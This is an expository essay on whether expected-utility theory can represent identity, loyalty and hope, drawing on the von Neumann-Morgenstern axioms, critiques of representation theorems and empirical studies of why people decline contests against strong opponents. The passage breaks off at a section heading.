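# Can expected-utility models represent identity, loyalty and hope?

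## Expected utility and what it means to represent a value

Expected-utility theory ranks a person's options under uncertainty by multiplying the utility of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and adding the results. Economists use it to model how people buy, work and invest, and many philosophers treat it as the leading account of rational choice. But people also act from a sense of who they are, out of loyalty to a friend or a team, and to keep a hope alive, often without seeking any further result. Writers disagree about whether a utility function can capture such concerns, partly because they use the words "outcome" and "represent" in different ways.

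Writers also use expected-utility theory for different purposes. Some use it to say how people should decide and others to describe how they do decide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* explains. Still others use it only to predict choices, and make no claim about the psychology behind them.

### A choice about an umbrella

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker could get wet, stay dry but have to carry the umbrella, or stay dry with free hands. Utilities are numbers that represent how the walker ranks these outcomes, here 0, 5 and 10. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

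The entry then changes the utilities to 2, 4 and 8. We can think of these as belonging to a second walker.

| | Wet | Dry, carrying | Dry, free | Expected utility of taking | Expected utility of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Second walker | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

Both walkers rank the outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between their utilities differ, so only the second should leave the umbrella at home. For the first walker, carrying the umbrella is exactly halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so it is worth the same as a 50% chance of walking dry without it and a 50% chance of a soaking. For the second, it is a third of the way up, so a one-in-three chance of the best outcome, with a soaking otherwise, is enough to match it. The forecast chance of dry weather is 40%, which is below the first walker's threshold and above the second's.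 Utility in this sense measures how a person trades outcomes against risk. It need not measure pleasure, and it is not measured in money.

### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed under what conditions a person's preferences fit such numbers. Their theorem derives the utilities from the preferences. The person compares lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and the comparisons must satisfy four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) gives them roughly as follows.

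Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Someone who violates transitivity by preferring L to M, M to N and N to L is vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together leave the person worse off.

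Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries L, M and N ranked from best to worst, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. An outcome would break this axiom if it were so terrible that no gain could offset even the smallest chance of it. People who refuse to trade certain values at all pose a problem for both continuity and completeness.

Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose an applicant prefers a post in Leeds to a post in York. She names one of them, and a funding body tosses a coin. She gets the post she named if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Independence requires her to name Leeds, because the outcome on tails is the same whichever post she names and so should not affect her ranking. Critics attack this axiom more often than any other, because in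 some experiments the shared part of two lotteries affects which one people choose.

According to the theorem, if a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms, then there is a utility function on outcomes such that one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. For a finite list of outcomes, the proof starts by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, the person can swap every outcome in a lottery for its matching gamble without changing the lottery's rank. Every lottery then becomes a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Its chance of the best is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility,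 which is the lottery's expected utility. Since the person prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, they rank lotteries by expected utility.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The result covers uniqueness as well as existence, so any two utility functions that fit the same ranking differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit. The encyclopedia compares this with converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. "Twice as much utility" therefore has no meaning, just as 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, but the ratio between two differences in utility does. For the same reason, we cannot tell from the first walker's 5 and the second walker's 4 which of them minds an umbrella more.

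### What counts as an outcome

The axioms constrain the pattern of a person's preferences but not what the preferences are about, so an outcome can be anything. Li's proof allows any non-empty finite set of outcomes. Its example uses a car, cash and a vacation, but a promise kept or a friend betrayed would also qualify. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility makes the same point about motives, noting that a person can prefer giving to charity over lavish dinners, or prefer dying to letting a child die, and still maximise expected utility.

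Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended the theorem to cases where people must supply their own probabilities, defined outcomes equally broadly. Savage (1972) called them consequences and counted anything that may happen to the person as one. His examples include money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. Decision theory began with monetary prizes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors let outcomes include any fact about the person's situation that matters to her.

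In practice, though, many applications use narrow models, which count only money, prizes and effort. Broad models may also include acts, feelings, relationships, beliefs or history among their outcomes. The complaint that expected-utility theory makes people selfish is fair to some narrow models but not to broad ones. For example, the economist Gary Becker's Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), assumes only that individuals maximise welfare as they conceive it, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic."

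A broad model may be able to fit any choice. A narrow model of a worker fails if she turns down the better-paid of two otherwise equal jobs, but a broad model can explain the same choice by adding a taste for something else. Becker's work on discrimination suggests how a modeller can add such tastes and still say something substantive. He added a term for prejudice, so that an employee might refuse to work under a woman or a Black manager even for good pay, and then worked out what would happen in a market of such people. He found that wage gaps would be much smaller than the prejudice itself wherever many firms could efficiently specialise in hiring the people others shunned. He also found that competition has no general tendency to eliminate prejudice among employees and customers. These results justify the added term because they go beyond the behaviour that suggested it, and evidence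 on wages and hiring bears on both. A further question is how finely a modeller can describe outcomes before the axioms stop ruling anything out.

Even with a broad list of outcomes, expected-utility theory disregards any utility or disutility in the act of gambling. The economist John Harsanyi stressed this in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987) and traced the point to von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves. He thought that many readers had misinterpreted the theory's utility functions by overlooking it.

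### Means, ends and other values

A thing has instrumental value if it is a means to something else, and non-instrumental value if it matters for its own sake or for what it expresses or makes up. The formula for expected utility treats the two differently. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a woman with pneumonia whose brother can give her penicillin or withhold it. She has a 90% chance of living with the drug and a 30% chance without it. Yudkowsky assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3.

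His utility function assigns a value to her survival but not to penicillin. The drug's value to him comes entirely from the probabilities that link it to her survival, so if he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her. No change in his beliefs about medicine would alter the value he assigns to her survival.

Identity, loyalty and hope can all have instrumental value. A vegetarian may refuse meat because her doctor advised it, a man may stand by a friend whose favours he expects to need, and a patient's hope may keep her going to physiotherapy. But people often still care about these things when they bring no further benefit. The vegetarian turns down a meat dish that a restaurant sent out by mistake and will throw away if she does not eat it. Refusing saves no animal and does nothing for her health, but eating it would go against who she takes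 herself to be. The man goes on visiting after his friend has stopped recognising him. The patient leaves a letter with her test results unopened over a weekend so that she can keep hoping. Waiting does not affect her treatment, because nothing can be done before Monday.

These cases are hard to fit to the formula because it assigns utility only to outcomes, so an option's expected utility comes entirely from where it may lead. If the vegetarian's outcomes are "hungry" and "fed", eating has the higher expected utility. To represent her refusal, the modeller has to include it in the outcome, so that she is choosing between "hungry, having kept to my principles" and "fed, having broken them". A broad model allows this, but a narrow model rules it out by definition.

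Representing a value with a utility function does not imply that the value is a hidden wish for satisfaction, though people often make that inference. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who argues that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it because of the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky says this reply confuses the expected utility of an action with the utility of an outcome. The outcome the mother valued was her son's survival. Her action had the highest expected utility of those available, but that is true of any action a maximiser chooses, whatever the maximiser cares about, so this gives no reason to think she valued a state of her own mind. Similarly, a man who keeps visiting his friend may value the visits or may value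 feeling like a loyal person. These are different utility functions, because a pill that produced the feeling would satisfy only the second.

### Three meanings of "represent"

A utility function can represent a person in at least three senses, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

In the weakest sense, a utility function represents a person's values if it reproduces a ranking the person already has. This is the sense used in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and, unless the context shows otherwise, here. If the person's preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms, such a function exists. When only a handful of choices have been observed, one is also easy to find, because a great many functions will fit them.

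A utility function may also predict choices that were not used to construct it. If we learn the first walker's utilities of 0, 5 and 10 from some gambles, we can predict that she will take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50% and leave it when the chance is lower. The second walker's threshold is two in three. Either prediction could be wrong, because the theorem does not guarantee that a person's utilities stay the same from one occasion to the next.

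Finally, the function does not identify the person's reasons. The first walker's 5 for carrying an umbrella could reflect a dislike of the weight, or it could equally reflect her self-image, if she thinks of herself as a person who does not fuss about weather and feels slightly ridiculous carrying one. With the same umbrella, she would have the same number and behave the same way every day in either case.

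Decision theorists disagree over whether utility is supposed to serve this last purpose. Psychological realists, as the encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility calls them, hold that the utility function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. Formalists, whose view is common among contemporary economists, hold that it is just a convenient way of writing down preferences. A formalist needs only a function that fits the vegetarian's choices, while a realist also has to ask whether that function measures her identity.

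### What representation theorems cannot do

Some philosophers have hoped that representation theorems would settle such questions by making the notions of belief and utility precise and proving that people ought to maximise expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argued that the theorems can accomplish neither task. They mainly had in mind theorems like Savage's, which derive both a person's degrees of belief and her utilities from her preferences, but they intended the argument to hold across different sets of axioms.

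They start from the point that a thing can be represented as something it is not. We can represent a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it is still a machine. In their second example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected-utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while leaving his preferences among actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain action would do so, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe his mind.

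The theorem's utility function is also unique, up to scale and zero point, only if we assume that the person ranks options by expected utility. Other rules can produce the same ranking. Suppose another walker assigns the first walker's three outcomes the values 1, 32 and 1,024, and ranks options by a weighted geometric mean, raising each value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. Taking the umbrella scores 32 and leaving it scores 16. She will agree with the first walker about every lottery over these outcomes, though she never computes an expected utility. We therefore can't tell from her preferences alone which rule she follows.

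To apply the theorem to actual people, its defenders must also assume that the utilities in the representation are the person's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg object to this assumption both as a factual claim about people and as a definition. If it is a factual claim, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is identical. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, subjects reliably violated independence, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found preference reversals that suggest people often violate transitivity too. If the assumption is instead a definition, "utility" just means whatever number the theorem assigns. People who break the axioms then have no utilities, and people who obey them maximise expected utility automatically, so the theory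 could not advise either group.

A modeller could fit the shopper's behaviour to expected utility by supposing that she enjoys a good bargain. Meacham and Weisberg accept that such explanations are possible, but warn that with enough of them "utility is just the residue of preference once belief is factored out." This is the most serious objection to broad models of identity and loyalty, since a modeller can always add a loyalty term after a surprising choice. I think the objection is strong against terms added that way, but much weaker against terms that a modeller fixes in advance and tests on new choices, as Becker's work on discrimination made possible.

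The attempt to justify the theory fails for a similar reason. If everyone ought to obey the axioms, it follows only that everyone ought to have preferences that some expected-utility maximiser could have. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones has a glass of aged single malt, and drinking it has the highest expected utility given what he believes and wants. He pours it down the sink instead. As long as his behaviour as a whole matches that of some puritanical maximiser, he has broken no axiom, even though he has acted against what he values.

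A defender could fall back on the claim that people ought to act *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this "gives up the game", because acting as if one maximised amounts to obeying the axioms, and the argument assumed from the start that people ought to do that. The axioms therefore need a separate defence. Savage, who used them to check his own decisions for consistency, admitted he could say little to someone who rejected them as a matter of taste. He could only report that when he caught himself preferring one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg favour a similarly modest defence of the rule of maximising expected utility. They would weigh its advantages and check it against considered judgments about cases, as philosophers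 do with claims in ethics.

An as-if model can still be useful for making predictions. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, defends such models and argues that the theories psychologists have proposed as replacements are also as-if models, because the mental processes they describe are too demanding for real people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. On this view, a model can account for people's choices without capturing the mechanism that produces them, and expected-utility theory is no worse than its rivals in that respect.

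Moscati's argument answers the complaint that expected-utility models are psychologically false, but not another of Meacham and Weisberg's objections, that some rival models predict choices more accurately. One such rival is cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people weighting probabilities unevenly. An as-if model is meant only to predict choices, so it has to predict them better than its rivals do.

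Prediction can also depend on the reasons that an as-if model leaves out. Suppose two walkers both give carrying an umbrella a utility of 5, one because of its weight and the other because of her self-image. With a 40% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 6, so both leave it. If they are then offered an umbrella that weighs almost nothing, the utility of carrying it might rise to 9 for the walker who minded the weight, so she takes it. The other still feels ridiculous holding an umbrella, so she leaves it at home.

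## Why people decline to compete against strong opponents

A club tennis player who turns down a match against the local champion may be protecting her pride, or she may think the match is not worth the effort. A narrow model that includes only prizes and effort is enough to explain the second reason, and many refusals that an onlooker would put down to pride.

### What prizes and effort explain

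Economists often model competition as a lottery contest, which Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Each player's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort, as in a raffle where players buy their own tickets and the losers get nothing back.

Suppose Ana and a rival compete for a prize of 100. Ana puts in x units of effort at a cost of c per unit, the rival puts in y units at a cost of k per unit, and both care only about the prize and their costs. Ana's expected payoff is

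100x/(x + y) − cx.

Ana adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it adds to her expected winnings, which happens when 100y/(x + y)² = c. The rival's condition is 100x/(x + y)² = k. Dividing the second condition by the first gives x/y = k/c, so Ana's chance of winning, p, is k/(c + k). Multiplying the first condition by x shows that she spends 100p(1 − p) on effort. Her expected payoff is therefore 100p − 100p(1 − p), or 100p².

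Ana wins half the time against an equal opponent, spends 25 and expects to come out 25 ahead. If effort costs her rival only a third as much as it costs her, her chance of winning falls to a quarter, she spends 18.75, and she expects to come out only 6.25 ahead. Her expected gain falls by three-quarters when her chance of winning halves because the gain is proportional to the square of that chance.

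If Ana could earn a sure 10 by doing something else, she should compete against the equal rival and decline to compete against the stronger one. Her utilities are the same in both cases, and pride plays no part in her choice. She breaks even against a rival whose effort costs about 46% as much as hers, which gives her about a 32% chance of winning. If she must decide whether to enter before learning which rival she faces, she should enter as long as the chance of meeting the stronger one is below 80%.

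In *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019), participants chose between a lottery contest and a sure payment. Fewer entered the contest when the payment was higher, as the theory predicts, but the payment affected entry less than predicted. Fewer people than predicted entered when the payment was low, and more than predicted entered when it was high.

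The alternative to a contest is often another contest. *The Ponds Dilemma* (Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, 2015) showed that who enters a contest depends on the alternative. When the alternative is a fixed payment, entry rises with ability. When people choose between a contest with large prizes and one with small prizes, the most able tend to choose the large prizes, and people of middling ability tend to choose the small ones, where the standard is lower. The least able split almost evenly, because they expect to win neither. A person of middling ability who chooses the contest with small prizes may therefore just be maximising her expected earnings.

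### The price of a strong rival in marathon running

Professional marathon runners decide about twice a year whether to race against strong opponents. In their 2013 working paper *The Distribution of Talent across Contests*, Azmat and Möller studied 35 large marathons from 1986 to 2009. The five major races (Berlin, Boston, Chicago, London and New York) had average prize budgets of about $222,000, compared with $26,000 for the rest, but they also drew stronger fields.

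Azmat and Möller used runners' origin to gauge their ability, because large prizes make people run faster and so make finishing times a poor guide. In 2009, 88 of the 100 fastest men came from Kenya or Ethiopia. They looked at how the 100 best men and the 100 best women from outside East Africa chose their races. They measured the opposition these runners would expect by the share of East Africans among a race's top 20 finishers the year before.

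Runners entered a marathon less often when they could expect more East African rivals, and more often when the prizes were larger. An organiser would have had to add $6,250 to the prize budget to offset one more such rival. The runners seem to have cared about money. In 2009, about 40% of prize winners could not have won more money with the same performance in any other marathon.

The estimate compares each race with itself over time and allows for general trends. It could still be wrong if a race became more attractive to everyone at once, for example by offering a bonus for a course record. More strong rivals and more of the runners they deter would then enter, making the deterrent effect look too small. Azmat and Möller therefore used rainfall and commodity prices in Kenya and Ethiopia, which affect how many East Africans find sponsors to race abroad but should not otherwise affect other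 runners' choices. These measures vary by year and not by race, so they could not provide a second estimate of the price of a rival. They did support a related prediction, that top-heavy prizes become less attractive as the opposition gets stronger.

The direction of the $6,250 estimate is more certain than its size. When Azmat and Möller used exchange rates to isolate changes in the value of the prizes, the estimated pull of prize money was about seven times as large. By the same calculation, the prize money needed to offset a rival falls to about $1,000, with a wide margin of error.

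Strong runners also avoided one another. Among the ten most important races, a 1% rise in the proportion of East African runners went with a 1.28% fall in the share of those runners who chose a major. The published version, Azmat and Möller (2018), also concludes that able contestants avoid competition as their numbers grow. Their model explains this using only prizes and effort. The highest efforts win, so a strong player can expect a profit only if she has fewer strong rivals than there are prizes. Suppose two contests, each with 20 places, have the same budget, but one gives it all to the winner and the other splits it between the top two. Once more than 5% of players are strong, most of the strong players choose the contest with two prizes.

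The data do not show that money is the runners' only motive. A runner who hated finishing behind faster rivals would also need a larger prize to face them, and the $6,250 would include compensation for that dislike. To separate the two motives, a researcher would have to hold the runner's chance of winning fixed.

### Effort against stronger rivals

The contest calculation also predicts how hard people try once they enter. Ana spends 25 against an equal but 18.75 against the stronger rival. The stronger rival also spends 6.25 less than it would against an equal, because Ana is less of a threat.

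The best-known evidence comes from golf. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport at the time. When Woods played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. According to Kellogg Insight's *golf lessons*, an article about the study, the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump. Brown found no evidence that the others took riskier shots and no statistically significant evidence that Woods intimidated them. Brown concluded that they were not trying as hard.

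Later work has undermined this result. Connolly and Rendleman (2014), in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars*, argued that Brown's design was faulty and that correcting it left no evidence of a superstar effect. According to *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017), the result changed when Connolly and Rendleman altered the sample or added missing tournaments. It also weakened when they allowed for shocks, such as bad weather, that affect everyone in a tournament.

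Babington and colleagues then ran their own tests on men's golf and on three new settings with a dominant athlete: women's golf with Annika Sörenstam, men's alpine skiing with Hermann Maier, and women's alpine skiing with Lindsey Vonn. Their estimates for men's golf were close to Brown's, but they could not rule out an effect of zero. They found no robust effect on highly ranked competitors in the other sports either, and weak evidence that low-ranked women skiers did better when Vonn was in the race. These results are compatible with theory, because in a contest with many entrants a star discourages the others only if the star's advantage is large enough, and a second prize gives them something to compete for even when first place is out of reach.

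Darts provides a cleaner test, because two players meet head to head, the draw is partly random, and neither can interfere with the other's throws. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analysed 4,776 professional contests. As the narrow model predicts, the weaker player did worse as the skill gap widened, even when the gap was moderate. But the stronger player did somewhat better as the gap widened, although the model predicts less effort. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke in close contests, or may dread the regret of losing to a much weaker opponent. The second explanation assumes that players mind losing for reasons other than the missed prize.

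Fernandez Slezak and Sigman found in *Do Not Fear Your Opponent* that chess players also moved more slowly and more accurately against stronger opponents. Their data came from about 30 million online games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves. The extra care used up time that players needed later, so they would have won more often by playing as they did against equals. This looks like an attempt not to lose, although players may have misjudged their time. It is hard to explain as a sensible saving of effort.

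### Bids in contests for nothing

In the laboratory, researchers can set the prize and measure effort exactly, usually by letting people buy chances of winning. If n equal players compete for a prize v, each should bid v(n − 1)/n², so two players competing for $8 should bid $2 each.

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 contest experiments. In 28 of them, participants bid significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72%. In some experiments, the average participant lost money.

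One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this in an earlier experiment, in which groups of four competed 30 times for a prize of 120 and then once for a prize of zero. Participants knew they would have to pay their bids and would receive nothing if they won. More than 40% bid anyway, and those who bid more when the prize was zero also tended to bid more for the real prize, although the correlation was modest (0.31).

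A modeller can represent the pleasure of winning by adding a term w to the prize v, so that players compete for v + w. Bids then rise in the same proportion as the total prize. If the pleasure of winning caused the whole 72% excess in bids, winning a prize of 100 would be worth another 72 on top of the prize.

A term this large would reverse Ana's decision. If she and her stronger rival both took this much pleasure in winning, the contest would be worth 172 × (1/4)², or 10.75, to her, so she would enter it rather than take the sure 10. The pleasure of winning can explain why people compete too much, but by itself it makes refusals to compete harder to explain.

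Participants may have made the zero-prize bids because the experimenter asked them to bid or because they misunderstood the game, rather than for pleasure. Sheremeta's review gives some support to the second explanation. In one experiment, players who should have bid 22.5 bid 29.3 on average when they had 60 to spend, but only 21.0 when they had 40. People who badly wanted to win could have bid well above 22.5 with either budget, whereas confused people who chose almost at random would bid more when they had more to spend.

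In *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 188 students bid both alone and in pairs. Before each pair settled on a bid, the partners sent each other a suggested bid with a message explaining it. Once the researchers accounted for other traits, bids for a zero prize no longer predicted ordinary bids, but messages that urged winning regardless of cost did. Bruner and colleagues suggest that some people may enjoy winning only when there is something to win. If so, a zero-prize contest would not measure that motive, although it was designed to.

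Evidence on computer opponents is mixed. Bruner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people bid about as much against a robot as against a person, which suggests that their bidding didn't depend on beating another person. Sheremeta cites another in which people overbid less against computers, but they knew the computer's bid in advance.

### Self-image and the opinion of others

The model can explain refusals only if losing is worse than just missing the prize. Suppose the loser also loses an amount of esteem, d. Each player now has 100 + d at stake, because winning both earns the prize and avoids the loss of esteem. The contest is worth (100 + d)p² − d to a player whose chance of winning is p. The table shows how this affects Ana.

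| Esteem lost by losing | Spending against an equal | Value of facing the equal | Value of facing the stronger rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 27.5 | 17.5 | −3.1 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | −12.5 |

As the loss grows, Ana becomes less willing to enter but tries harder if she does. At a loss of 20, she is indifferent between taking the sure 10 and playing an equal opponent, but if she plays, she spends a fifth more than the narrow model predicts. A single term can therefore explain why some people avoid contests and others overspend in them.

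If people feel both a pleasure in winning and a pain in losing, their bids depend only on the sum of the two, so bids alone cannot show how large each one is. The decision to enter separates them, because the pleasure makes entry more attractive and the pain makes it less so. Boosey and colleagues needed both a joy of winning and the regret of having given up the sure payment and then lost to explain what their participants spent.

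Esteem can mean a person's opinion of herself, which the economist Botond Kőszegi modelled in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (2006). The person in his model cares about material results, but also gets "ego utility" from believing she has the ability to do well at an ambitious task. If she would learn more about her ability from that task than from a safer one, she may at first avoid it. If her performance disappoints her, she may later become too ambitious. When the two tasks are equally informative, she tends to choose overconfidently.

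The prospect of learning about their own ability can deter people from competing. Suppose a chess player thinks there is a 60% chance that she is gifted. Against a good club rival, she would win half the time if gifted and a tenth of the time if not, so she expects to win 34% of the time. A win would raise her belief to 88% and a loss would lower it to 45%, which average out to 60% when weighted by their probabilities. If her satisfaction with her self-image rose in proportion to her belief, playing would not change how satisfied she expects to be. But if she enjoys being able to think of herself as probably gifted, she has a reason to decline, because a loss would take her belief below one half and she expects to lose about two times out of three.

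Now she considers playing a grandmaster, who would beat her 98% of the time if she is gifted and 99% of the time if she is not. A loss would leave her belief at almost 60%. Someone protecting her self-image should therefore worry most about the opponent against whom a game would reveal the most about her ability, who may be only slightly stronger than she is. In the narrow model, the contest is worth less the stronger the opponent is. If people refused to play slightly stronger rivals but willingly played champions for the same prize, that would be evidence for the self-image explanation.

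Mr. Humman, a character in the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, behaves much like this. He considers himself one of the best players in his town's chess club but has not played the local champion for years. When social pressure pushes him into a game with a visiting master, he decides not to use his best opening, on the grounds that it would be unsporting, so a defeat would be weaker evidence of how good he is.

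Esteem can also mean the opinion of others. *Contests for Perception* (Reichert, 2025) models two players who compete in front of an observer who learns only who won. Each player has either high or low ability. The players know each other's ability, but the observer knows only how common high ability is. Winning raises the observer's estimate of a player's ability and losing lowers it. The players want a high estimate, so they will work to win even with no money at stake.

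The size of this prize depends on how much the observer learns about ability from the result. For players of given abilities, effort peaks when high and low ability are equally likely, and falls toward zero as the observer becomes certain of their abilities. A wider gap between high and low ability usually discourages effort, but in this model it can increase effort up to a point, because winning becomes better evidence of talent. Reichert's model could help explain zero-prize bids, at least where other people learn the result. It does not directly explain refusals, because Reichert sets the value of staying out at zero so that both players always take part. A fuller model would also have to include what observers conclude about someone who declines.

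Other feelings can lead people to enter contests they are likely to lose. Some may compete for the honour of a group they belong to, and others may enjoy the hope of winning while it lasts.

### A lottery and a match with the same odds

Two choices would separate the effect of these feelings from the effects of prizes and effort. A woman buys a lottery ticket that costs 5 and has a 10% chance of paying 100, but then refuses a match against a strong player. She believes she has a 10% chance of winning the match, the prize is also 100, and the entry fee and effort together would be as bad for her as paying 5.

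The lottery and the match are the same in material terms, so no utility function over money and effort can rank one above doing nothing and the other below it. The narrow model therefore fails whatever her attitude to risk. For someone who values money in proportion to its amount, the lottery is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. If losing the match also means a loss of esteem that she values at d, the match is worth 5 − 0.9d. This is negative when d is above 5.56, so a loss of esteem worth about an eighteenth of the prize would be enough to explain her refusal. If winning would also give her pleasure that she values at w, d has to exceed 5.56 + w/9 for her to refuse.

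There is a separate dispute about whether a modeller can add such a term without making the theory empty. A researcher would first have to rule out other causes, and since a small loss of esteem is enough to make someone decline to compete, other small influences may be enough too.

*Measuring Preferences for Competition* (Lozano and Reuben, 2022) reports the experiment closest to this test. In it, 224 people in Maastricht chose how they would be paid, then added up two-digit numbers for four minutes. Under competitive pay, a participant earned a high rate per correct sum if she did best in her group and a low rate otherwise. Under individual pay, a lottery determined which of the two rates she earned. Participants chose repeatedly as the lottery's odds improved, and they also stated their chance of coming first.

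Someone who cares only about money should switch to the lottery as soon as its odds beat her own chance of winning. Suppose she thinks she has a 40% chance but switches when the lottery offers only 30%. She gives up ten percentage points to avoid competing. If each sum pays €4 for a win and €1 for a loss, and she solves 15 sums, this lowers her expected earnings by 0.1 × 3 × 15 = €4.50.

Among participants whose choices allowed a measurement, 45% were willing to pay to compete and 30% were willing to pay to avoid competing. Most kept the same leaning across repeated choices. About 95% of the sets of choices were consistent with maximising expected utility, so a taste for or against competition need not make a person's choices incoherent. A related paper, *Estimating Preferences for Competition from Convex Budget Sets* (Lozano and Reuben, 2021), represents this taste with two terms in the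 utility function, one that works through payoffs and one through attitudes to risk.

In their 2022 experiment, Lozano and Reuben assigned the groups at random, so participants never decided whether to face someone they knew to be strong. The experiment falls short of the full test in this one respect.

### Risk, mistaken beliefs and dislike of competing

Risk aversion explains many ordinary refusals. Even against an equal, Ana spends 25 for a 50% chance of winning 100, and a cautious person might prefer a sure 10. But risk aversion cannot explain why someone would accept the lottery and refuse the match, since both carry the same risk. Lozano and Reuben controlled for risk aversion in the same way, by giving both payment schemes the same two possible rates.

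Studies of competition can mislead if the options they compare carry different risks. In Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment, *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, twice as many men as women chose a tournament over a fixed rate per correct answer. As a control, participants also chose between these payment schemes for a task they had already completed. That choice still involved risk, confidence and reluctance to learn one's rank, but not the thrill or fear of performing in a competition. A large gender gap remained after the researchers accounted for this choice, so men and women seemed to differ in their taste for competition. In *Gender Differences in Tournament Choices*, van Veldhuizen (2022) separated the causes with a new experiment and traced the entire gap to risk attitudes and self-confidence. Lozano and Reuben also found no gender difference in the taste for competition, though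 they found that many individual men and women have such a taste.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to exclude as an explanation. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, the match is worth entering only if the chance of winning is above 5%. A woman whose real chance is 10% but who thinks it is 4% will refuse for purely material reasons. So the test has to use the chance she believes she has, and she may not report it accurately. Mr. Humman puts his chance of beating the master at 40% but turns down a bet at three to one. If his figure were right, the bet would gain him an average of $60 for every $100 staked. Either he does not believe his own figure, or he dislikes betting.

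Lozano and Reuben paid participants for accurate estimates and showed them how their expected rank translated into a chance of winning. They also found that people who gave less stable estimates of their rank did not show more extreme tastes for or against competition. This makes it less likely that errors in belief produced the result, but does not exclude a steady bias, such as habitual modesty. People may also prefer a lottery because its odds are exact, while they have to guess the odds of a match. But a general preference for exact odds would have pushed participants towards the lottery, and more of them leaned towards competing than towards the lottery.

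A person may also dislike competing whether she wins or loses, because she finds it tense or unfriendly. In the example, a flat dislike greater than 5 would produce the same refusal as a loss of esteem above 5.56. Changing the odds would distinguish these two explanations. If the chance of winning is now 80% and the cost is 75, the lottery is still worth 5. Someone whose esteem would fall by 6 if she lost now expects a loss of only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so she accepts the match, while someone with a flat dislike of 5.4 still refuses.

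Lozano and Reuben interpreted their 2022 results using a model with a flat term of this kind, but they also varied the odds indirectly by having people compete in groups of three and six. Losing is more likely in a group of six, so a fixed loss of esteem should have made people less willing to compete in one, but participants were more willing to pay to compete in the larger groups. Perhaps coming first out of six is more satisfying than coming first out of three, or coming second to one of five rivals is less embarrassing than coming second to one of two.

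## Putting non-instrumental values into the description of outcomes

Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket but refuses a match with the same odds, cost and prize. Her choices break the axioms only if losing the match and losing the lottery are the same outcome. Defenders of expected-utility theory usually reply that these are different outcomes if she cares how she loses. She can then value "beaten by a rival" and "held the wrong ticket" differently, as the loss-of-esteem term allows. Philosophers call this move redescription, or describing outcomes in more detail so that choices that seemed to break an axiom no longer do. Almost any non-instrumental value can enter the theory this way, so the case for broad models depends largely on whether redescription is legitimate.

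### The second-largest slice of cake

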